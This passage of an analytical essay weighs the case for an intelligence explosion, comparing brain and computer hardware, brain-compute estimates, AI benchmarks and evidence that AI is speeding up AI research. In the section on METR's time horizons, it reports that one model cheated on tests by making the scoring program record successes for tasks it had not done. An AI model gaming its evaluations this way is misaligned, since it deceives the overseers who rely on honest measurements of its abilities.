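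An emulation that programmers could edit is a better answer to Chalmers's doubt. They could save a copy, change the emulation, test it, and restore the saved copy if the change did harm. They could also try a different change on each of a thousand copies at once. Chalmers accepts that modifying emulations, or running them on faster hardware, might lead to AI+, but he treats these as additions to emulation. The distinction matters because someone still has to find changes that help. Random changes to a working brain would probably do more harm than good, so an editable emulation is extendible only if its programmers understand it fairly well or can tolerate a very large number of failures.

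### The premise that carries the weight

A machine slightly beyond human level is still far from AI++. The amplification premise covers the remaining distance. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that each step in his argument has a minimum size by definition, so the steps can't keep shrinking. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether each machine could design a successor that exceeds it by at least that minimum.

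A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied the argument by imagining a "superteacher", someone trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody expects. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the capacity of the human brain may limit them all. A defender of the original argument has to explain why designing AI is different. One possible answer is that a designer can change the machine's capacity, while a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain.

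Chalmers's own evidence for proportionality is thin. He observes that Alan Turing differed from an average person by a relatively small amount, yet Turing helped design the computer and the average person designs nothing as important. The example shows that small differences in ability can have large effects, but not that good designers can produce better ones, because the computers of Turing's day were not better designers than Turing.

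The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, or for every kind of machine. If superintelligence meant 100 times human intelligence on some reasonable measure, 49 successive gains of 10% would be enough. The argument also doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. Chalmers restates it using any ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming. But a machine could become an extraordinary programmer and remain mediocre at medicine or diplomacy, and so not be superintelligent. Chalmers replies that it might still be able to build another system that was good at those fields.

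AI systems that do AI research could provide evidence for or against the proportionality thesis. Researchers could keep the computing budget and the amount of human help fixed, and measure how much each system improves its successor. Gains that held steady or grew over several generations would support the thesis, while steadily shrinking gains would count against it. The choice of scale would matter, because the same results can look like steady growth on one scale and a slowdown on another. Performance on real scientific and engineering problems would be more informative than an abstract score.

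Chalmers suspected that the prospects for a full intelligence explosion depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on it. If the thesis fails because no algorithm can be much better than a human mind, he suggests, computers might still run human-level minds very fast and in large numbers. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and he thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, if not mice. Such a being would require hardware that could run minds at roughly that speed.

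## How the physical limits of computers and brains compare

Computers have much faster parts than brains and can be much larger. In his 2014 book, Bostrom listed ten advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. The hardware figures are easy to check, but it is harder to say how much the better hardware would increase intelligence.

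### Speed, size and storage

A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs through about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Anything a brain does in under a second therefore can't involve much more than a hundred steps in a row. Brains compensate by doing an enormous number of things at once. This works well for recognising a face, but badly for a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

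Signals also travel faster in machines. Nerve fibres carry pulses at up to 120 metres per second, while light travels at 300 million. At 100 metres per second, a signal takes one millisecond to cross 10 cm of brain. Light covers the same distance three million times faster, in about 0.3 nanoseconds. Bostrom calculated how large a system could be if a signal had to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. A brain would have to be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres, whereas an electronic system could fill about 6 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, roughly the size of a dwarf planet.

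Neither figure is a practical limit. A brain of 0.11 cubic metres would have about 80 times the volume of a human one, so signal speed alone doesn't explain why ours are so small. Bostrom names skull size and the body's energy supply as the main limits. A signal in a brain crosses 10 cm in a fifth of the shortest time between a neuron's pulses, but a processor in a computer the size of a dwarf planet could go through 20 million clock cycles while waiting for one reply. Very large computers are therefore best at work that splits into parts processors can finish without constantly exchanging results.

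Engineers can keep adding processors to a computer, while a human brain is limited to slightly under 100 billion neurons. But more hardware doesn't guarantee more intelligence. Sperm whales, for example, have brains about five times as large as ours.

Human working memory holds only four or five items at once. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory contains about a billion bits, far less than a cheap smartphone can store. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts the brain's memory at about 10¹⁵ bytes, eight million times as much. The estimates probably differ because Bostrom's describes what a person has learned, while Sharma's is based on what all the synapses could physically hold. On Sharma's figure, a computer would need a thousand one-terabyte drives to match a brain, but it has the advantage that its owner can add more.

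Neurons are also less reliable than transistors, so a brain needs several to carry one bit of information reliably. Brains tire after a few hours of work and decline after a few decades. Chips fail too, but a technician can replace one and reload its data.

### Copying, editing and pooling

Most of the advantages Bostrom attributes to software follow from the fact that a program is a file. Anyone with enough hardware can copy it quickly, and each copy has all the original's knowledge, whereas a child is born with almost none of what its parents learned. Engineers can also change a program, test it and undo the change. A group of copies with one goal, which Bostrom calls a "copy clan", would avoid the disputes that slow down human organisations. The copies could also share memories, giving each of a billion copies everything the others had learned in the past hour.

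The remaining software advantage is that designers could add new mental modules. People see effortlessly because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision, but they have to use general-purpose thinking for engineering. A machine could have equally specialised modules for engineering, programming or business strategy.

Some of these advantages have drawbacks. Identical copies have the same blind spots, so a mistake that one makes may get past all the others. Changing a weight in a trained model is easy, but few people could say which of a trillion weights to change. Sharing memories requires a standard format, and Bostrom thinks the first brain emulations would not have one. Memory sharing therefore favours AI over copied brains, which supports the narrow claim as well as the broad one.

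In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton (2023) explains how copies of a trained neural network share what they learn. Thousands of copies start with identical weights. Each processes different data and calculates how it would change every weight, then all the copies apply the average of those changes. With two copies, for example, if one reading law would raise a weight by 0.04 and one reading chemistry would lower it by 0.02, both raise it by 0.01. Doing this for every weight tends to produce a model that is better at both subjects.

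This works because each weight plays the same role in every copy. No two people have identically wired brains, so a teacher can't pass on the changes in her synapses. She has to put what she knows into words, and her pupil's brain has to adjust until he can produce similar answers. Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton as saying that copies of an AI model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they share. The blog post *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?* puts human communication at 39 to 60 bits per second. At 39 bits per second, a trillion bits would take about 800 years. But this comparison overstates the difference in useful knowledge, because much of a trillion-bit update may be redundant, while a two-second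 sentence such as "This mould kills bacteria" can tell an expert a great deal.

Hinton also argues that copies of a model behave identically only on precisely manufactured digital hardware, which uses a lot of energy. Analog hardware could use far less if each device learned to exploit its own physical quirks, as a brain does. But what it learned would then work only on that device and would be lost when the device failed. On this account, a brain uses little energy because it relies on its own physical quirks, and for the same reason it cannot copy what it knows to another brain.

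### Learning from little data

In an interview that Digital Scholarship quotes, Hinton said the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots held far more knowledge than any person. He took this to suggest that chatbots had a better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

Chatbots learn from far more text than any person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need over 20,000 years to read a trillion words, and developers train leading models on several trillion. Chatbots may store more knowledge per connection than brains do, but people seem to learn more from each example.

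Hinton's *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021) describes a puzzle of this kind in human vision. The visual system has about 10¹³ synapses, but a child's eyes settle on something only about 10⁹ times in the first ten years, so there are about 10,000 synapses to adjust for every glance. Hinton proposes that different patches of the visual system solve this by learning from one another as well as from the eyes. Children also inherit some of the brain's structure through evolution, which a count of their glances leaves out.

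Pooling what copies of an AI learn can make up for inefficient learning when there is plenty of data, because thousands of copies can divide up a library. It helps much less when data are scarce. If doctors have recorded only 50 cases of a new disease, a thousand copies have no more cases to study than one doctor has.

### How much computing a brain does

Researchers usually measure computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. As *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, brains don't do this kind of arithmetic, so any FLOP/s figure for them involves translating their activity into equivalent arithmetic.

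In 1998, Bostrom made an early estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied his figure of 500 trillion synapses by 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and got roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true figure couldn't be much higher, and might be much lower because many neurons seem to do the same job. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier compared the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with computer programs that find edges in images. He scaled the result up to the whole brain and got 10¹⁴ operations per second.

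The most detailed investigation is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to do everything a brain can do, given the right software. He put the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

Carlsmith's own summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), sets out the main calculation. He thought an average neuron most plausibly fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, whereas Bostrom had assumed 100. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the brain would then carry 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations to compute the effect of each signal, and 100 to a million operations per second to compute when each neuron fires. Together these give a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

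Newer estimates have not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, while Sharma uses 10¹⁶ and treats anything from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ as reasonable. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher range, 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸, and a separate estimate of 6.2 × 10¹⁸. That range assumes that every neuron fires at its maximum rate, which the paper puts at 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. This is at least a thousand times Carlsmith's average firing rate, so the range describes a theoretical peak rather than a brain's ordinary activity.

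Most of the disagreement is about which biological details matter. A simple model treats a signal's effect on the next neuron as one multiplication, while a detailed model tracks the chemistry and electrical changes inside the cell. Even for the retina, Moravec's edge-detection method gives 10⁹ calculations per second, whereas estimates based on neural networks that predict the output of real retinal cells are 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain multiplies these figures by between a thousand and a million, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or something else.

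More data might not show how many operations a brain performs. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, yet they couldn't usefully explain how it processed information. If neuroscientists can't tell which processes in a brain do the computing, they can't reliably count its operations.

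A copy of a particular brain might need much more computing power than a machine that only matched its abilities. Sotala cites a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s for such copies, known as uploads.

Clock speed alone is a misleading way to compare computers with brains. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which on Carlsmith's best guess is roughly equal to one brain. The chip's clock runs millions of times faster than neurons fire, but the brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses working in parallel. Running a mind of that size a thousand times faster would take about a thousand H100s, which would have to exchange results quickly enough to keep up.

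### What 20 watts buys

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing hardware at Colossus 2, a data centre owned by SpaceXAI, can draw about 946 megawatts, as much as 47 million brains. By November 2026, Epoch ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site first, at about 1,037 megawatts, or 52 million brains. These figures are for capacity, not actual use, and they exclude cooling. The 20 watts also excludes the rest of the body. A whole person at rest uses about 100 watts, so Colossus 2 could draw as much power as 9.5 million people at rest.

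Comparing computation gives a very different answer. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s from July 2026, or about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations per second. The number of brains this equals depends on the estimate used for a brain's computing power.

| Estimate of one brain | Operations per second | Brains matched by Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 11 million |
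| Carlsmith's best guess | 10¹⁵ | 1.1 million |
| Sharma's central value | 10¹⁶ | 110,000 |
| Bostrom's upper estimate | 10¹⁷ | 11,000 |

In every row, Colossus 2 matches the computing power of fewer brains than the 47 million it could power, so the brain is probably more efficient. But if Carlsmith's lowest figure of 10¹³ is right, Colossus 2 matches 110 million brains and is more efficient than the brain.

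That lead may also shrink. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), an H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per second for each watt. At that efficiency, 10¹⁵ operations per second takes about 700 watts, or 35 times what a brain uses. If chips keep improving by 40% a year, they will close this gap in about 11 years, or about 24 years if a brain's work is equivalent to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The trend may not continue, but Sharma's figures for the minimum energy that computing requires suggest that chips are still far from the physical limit.

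Energy efficiency has little effect on how intelligent a single machine could become, because its owners can build another power station. It matters much more to whether humans or machines do most of the world's thinking. Sharma calculates that if humanity devoted all the energy it uses to AI at 2026 efficiency, it could run the equivalent of about two billion human brains, compared with the roughly eight billion that already exist. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but it suggests that machines would need better chips, better algorithms or far more energy to outnumber us by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that demand for computing is growing faster than efficiency.

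### From a higher ceiling to an earlier arrival

Bostrom was confident that machines could go much further than brains, but *Superintelligence 5* makes clear that he didn't base this on knowing the limit of either. A simple argument supports at least part of his view. If a computer can reproduce whatever a brain does, the machine's limit can't be lower than the brain's. Engineers could then run the same mind faster, give it more memory and make copies, and at least one of these changes would probably help.

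How much these physical advantages would help is less certain. In *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, the philosophers Schneider and Mandik agree that silicon seems to be a better medium for processing information than the brain, but they share Vinge's doubt that more speed is enough for a qualitatively greater intelligence. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more than speed or memory, though they are harder to predict. This part of the case also has the least evidence, because nobody can measure algorithms that haven't been invented.

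Machines' higher physical limits are therefore a good reason to expect them to go furthest, but this is only weak evidence about which route will succeed first. Jet aircraft can fly much faster than balloons, but balloons carried people more than a century earlier. To conclude that machines will come first, we must also assume that people can create the necessary software before they can make any rival route work. Bostrom's 2009 essay listed the advantages of machines but left open whether human-level AI would take decades or centuries.

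His 1998 forecasts offer a partial test. He expected the best supercomputers to reach 10¹⁷ operations per second, his upper estimate for the brain, between about 2015 and 2024. They did so on time, and Carlsmith noted in 2020 that Japan's Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷. Superintelligence did not arrive with this hardware.

A computer powerful enough to run a mind may be far too weak to train one. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that used about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Training turns extra hardware into better software to some extent, because it finds programs that nobody would know how to write by hand, but developers still need suitable data and a training method that works.

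If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it has performed about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. Colossus 2 could in theory perform as many in about 15 minutes. If superintelligence needed only that much computation, a company could make thousands of attempts a year. So either the method must be harder to find than the computing power, or learning must take far more computation than a human lifetime suggests, perhaps because evolution gives the brain much of its ability before learning begins.

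The ease of testing changes to software directly affects how soon machine superintelligence could arrive, because researchers don't have to wait for a child to grow up to see the results. Quick experiments make it easier to search for the right software, but we can't tell from them how long the search will take.

### When experiments set the pace

A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person would not cure diseases a million times faster, because it would still have to wait for experiments. Cells take hours to divide, and a clinical trial may need to follow patients for five years. If a research project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking would only double its speed. If thinking takes up 90% of the time, the project could go at most ten times faster.

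Clock speed matters most in fields such as mathematics, where researchers rarely have to wait for experiments. In medicine or materials science, better judgement about which experiment to run, or enough copies of the machine to supervise a thousand experiments at once, would often help more than speed. A more intelligent machine might also learn as much from one experiment as people learn from ten.

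Waiting for experiments would reduce a machine's lead over a biologically enhanced human scientist, but it wouldn't give her the advantage, because she would have to wait for the same cells to divide. Nor would it make the machine less intelligent, just as a scientist doesn't become less intelligent while her samples are in the incubator.

Physical processes slow AI research more than they slow mathematics, but less than they slow medicine. AI experiments mostly run on computers, so there are no cells or patients to wait for, but a large training run can take weeks and a new chip factory takes years to build. An AI that worked out a better design in a second would still have to wait for both.

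## Building artificial intelligence directly

To train an AI model, developers need a network, plenty of examples and a way to score the network's output, but they don't need to know how a brain thinks. Scoring is easy in the long first stage of training, because the text itself shows which word came next.

In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. Suppose its developers want it to repair faulty software. The model writes a hundred repairs for the same fault, a test program runs each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that repairs like the successful ones become more likely. Nobody has to explain how a good programmer finds a fault, and the model may learn a method that no programmer uses.

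Models have improved partly because developers have used more computation and data, and partly because they have found better algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of algorithms by measuring how long it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. A developer using the same chips could therefore have trained a far better model in 2026 than in 2019.

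Developers usually try an idea on small models first. Then they train a large one, test it, study its failures, write new training tasks aimed at those failures, and train again. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. That period is shorter than a human pregnancy, and a child then needs many years to grow old enough to do research.

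A short cycle helps only if developers can tell whether a change was an improvement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where people may not know for years whether the choice was good. This route therefore requires a way to recognise intelligent work, though it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Much of the disagreement about where it leads concerns how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that are hard to check.

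### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks this measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. Models tend to succeed at tasks that take people a minute and fail at those that take days. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours completes half the tasks that take skilled people two hours, though it might finish one in five minutes.

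METR's original chart, published in 2025, showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently, it has doubled about every four months, an eightfold rise each year. METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates were within the earlier margins of error.

By May the larger set was also nearly too easy to measure the best model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the set could barely show where the model would start to fail. The problem had begun with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval Understanding AI reports as 5 to 66 hours. In June METR could not produce a robust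 figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on the tests, getting the scoring program to record successes without doing the tasks.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single point on it. METR treats the average time of the people who finished a task as exact, even when very few people tried it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

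Fithian (2026) tested in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* whether difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time a task takes people. Using 26 AI systems and the same 228 tasks, he found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but climbs steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though the chart shows both as the same tenfold gain.

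In November METR published results on a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task where a computer can't check the answer.

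### Tests built from new problems

A model that has read much of the internet may have seen the answers to an old test, so test designers write new tests. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. People can solve every game, but the best AI score at the March launch was 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On its results pages, the foundation later reported scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

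On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages its memory. That harness used features designed by OpenAI, so ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models. Some of the rise may be due to developers practising on similar games. Even so, a model that could only repeat what it had read would do poorly in a game whose rules it had to discover.

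FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected version, with 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 in September and then solved the only problem that no AI had solved. The corrections can't account for a rise of that size. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish very good models from better ones.

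Epoch's Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many tests into one scale, so that harder tests still measure progress after models master the easier ones. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate of the trend, 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

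A point on the index has no obvious meaning, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, in line with the recent trend in METR's measurements. The index ranks models fairly well but is less good at showing how much better one model is than another, because equal steps on the scale may not reflect equal gains in what a model can do outside the tests.

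### The same models at work

AI companies have begun to publish how well their models perform on real assignments. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November with success rates, which TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) summarises. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for assignments that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours.

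*ИИ-агенты OpenAI* and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) report figures that differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages do not show.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Assignments agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
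| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise since March doesn't measure only how much the models improved. The figures understate the improvement if researchers became more ambitious, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the longest tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the work might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap unexplained.

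These short horizons are compatible with OpenAI's 46% if success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. An agent can complete nearly half of the tasks that would take a person three hours and still fail one in five of those that would take 15 minutes. Such an agent is very useful to a researcher who checks its work, but poorly suited to running a laboratory unsupervised.

### When AI speeds up AI research

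Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would start an intelligence explosion. AI systems could begin to speed up AI research well before that, by writing code and running experiments for human researchers. If they do, the next model arrives sooner and then helps build the one after it.

Cunningham and colleagues show why this does not guarantee an explosion. Their model has two feedback loops. In the first, past algorithmic discoveries directly affect the search for new ones, either by making them easier to find or by using up the easy ideas. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which then find better algorithms.

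The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the strengths of the two links in the second loop gives that loop's strength. If the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1, progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips. If they add up to less than 1, progress slows unless the supply of people and chips keeps growing.

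Suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.4. If a 1% improvement in algorithms makes models 0.5% more capable, and models that are 1% more capable raise the rate of discovery by 0.8%, the second loop adds 0.4. The total is 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1, so progress gradually dies out. If models became more useful to researchers, so that the 0.8% rose to 1.4%, the second loop would add 0.7 and bring the total to 1.1, enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. The total could fall below 1 again if researchers ran short of data, or of computing power for experiments.

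Cunningham and colleagues then put rough empirical estimates into the model. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive, and they estimated the actual figure at about 9%. Over a year's progress of 14 points, gains of 9% per point compound to make research about 3.3 times as productive, compared with about 7 times for gains of 15%. They call the calculation tentative, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future because they see evidence that the 9% figure has been rising.

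Anthropic's own measures have risen quickly. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. In a September post, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to ratings by its own models. Neither number measures progress directly, because other work can hold research back, as waiting for experiments does. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, calculates that instant coding would at most double the output of someone who spends half her time coding.

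The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings at length. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on its version of Epoch's index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

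METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. Rodriguez's best guess, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true and nothing else held research back, progress would be 12 times as fast, but METR estimates that it is twice as fast. Either the staff overestimate the help they get, or other parts of research don't speed up along with their work. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and in November it described the new self-reports as hard to interpret.

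METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's own earlier ones. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached the threshold it had set itself, at which AI would let it make two years of progress in one. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more but did not report a sustained doubling. METR's judgement comes from outside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot check much of METR's case.

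Some of them interpret the public record differently. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training computation doesn't settle this, because money also buys staff, data and computing power for experiments. The redacted material might settle it, but economists can't use it.

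Even a real doubling caused entirely by AI would not show that the process could sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) mathematically separates rapid progress from self-amplification. Productive researchers can make rapid progress without a self-amplifying loop, and a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. Companies that learn from one another can also form such a loop together even if none has one alone. METR's doubling and the 9% estimate could therefore both be right.

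People still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, though an assistant can be that valuable without deciding what to try.

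### Are current models only copying people?

Some researchers think today's methods will stall well short of superintelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. He has long argued that text contains too little about how the physical world behaves, and that a machine must learn to predict the results of its actions before it can plan as people and animals do.

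LeCun objects to one kind of AI and proposes another. If he is right, machine superintelligence may take longer and look quite different from a chatbot, but it would still be designed or trained. His argument favours genetics and brain emulation only in that they would have more time to develop.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who advocates raising human intelligence through genetics, makes a different objection. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the skills and knowledge a person has accumulated, from fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new. Benson-Tilsen argues that current models have absorbed an enormous amount of crystallised intelligence from human writing but have little fluid intelligence. That would explain why they do best where there are plenty of human examples, need so many more examples than people do, and rarely come up with good new concepts. He accepts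 that reinforcement learning and the speed of computers explain some of the rapid progress so far. But if most of that progress comes from absorbing what people already know, it is weak evidence that developers have found the ideas they need for a superhuman mind.

He doubts the feedback argument for a related reason. If the missing ideas are conceptual, faster coding won't do much to find them.

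Unsolved problems test AI directly, because there is no human solution to copy. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the results include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one special class of objects. It adds that this proof did not follow the standard procedure. Rodriguez also mentions AI helping to settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years.

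A proof that passes Lean is strong evidence, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Passing Lean also doesn't show that a result is important or new. The 722 unchecked manuscripts deserve much less weight until specialists have read them, which will take a while.

If some of the checked results are new and substantial, the strongest version of the copying objection is wrong, because a model that only reproduced human answers could not prove what no human had proved. Benson-Tilsen could reply that the model combined known techniques and had a great many attempts, with a computer rejecting the failures. That may be true, but a lot of human mathematics also combines known techniques, and a system that did this better than any mathematician would be superhuman at that part of the subject.

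His narrower claim about concepts has held up better. A proof can be checked, but there is no such check for deciding which theorem is worth proving or for inventing the idea that opens up a new field. METR's failed test designs and OpenAI's credits for core ideas both suggest that models are weak at this kind of work. Codex's contributions to GPT-6.2 Astra are early signs that the weakness may be shrinking, though the evidence for them comes from the recollections of a few researchers. Even models that can prove theorems still need far more data than people do.

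### Superhuman at what?

Mathematics is much broader than chess, so superhuman skill at it would be more impressive than Deep Blue's victory. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, claimed in November that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". He was promoting his company's product, but the FrontierMath results make the claim plausible for well-defined mathematical problems.

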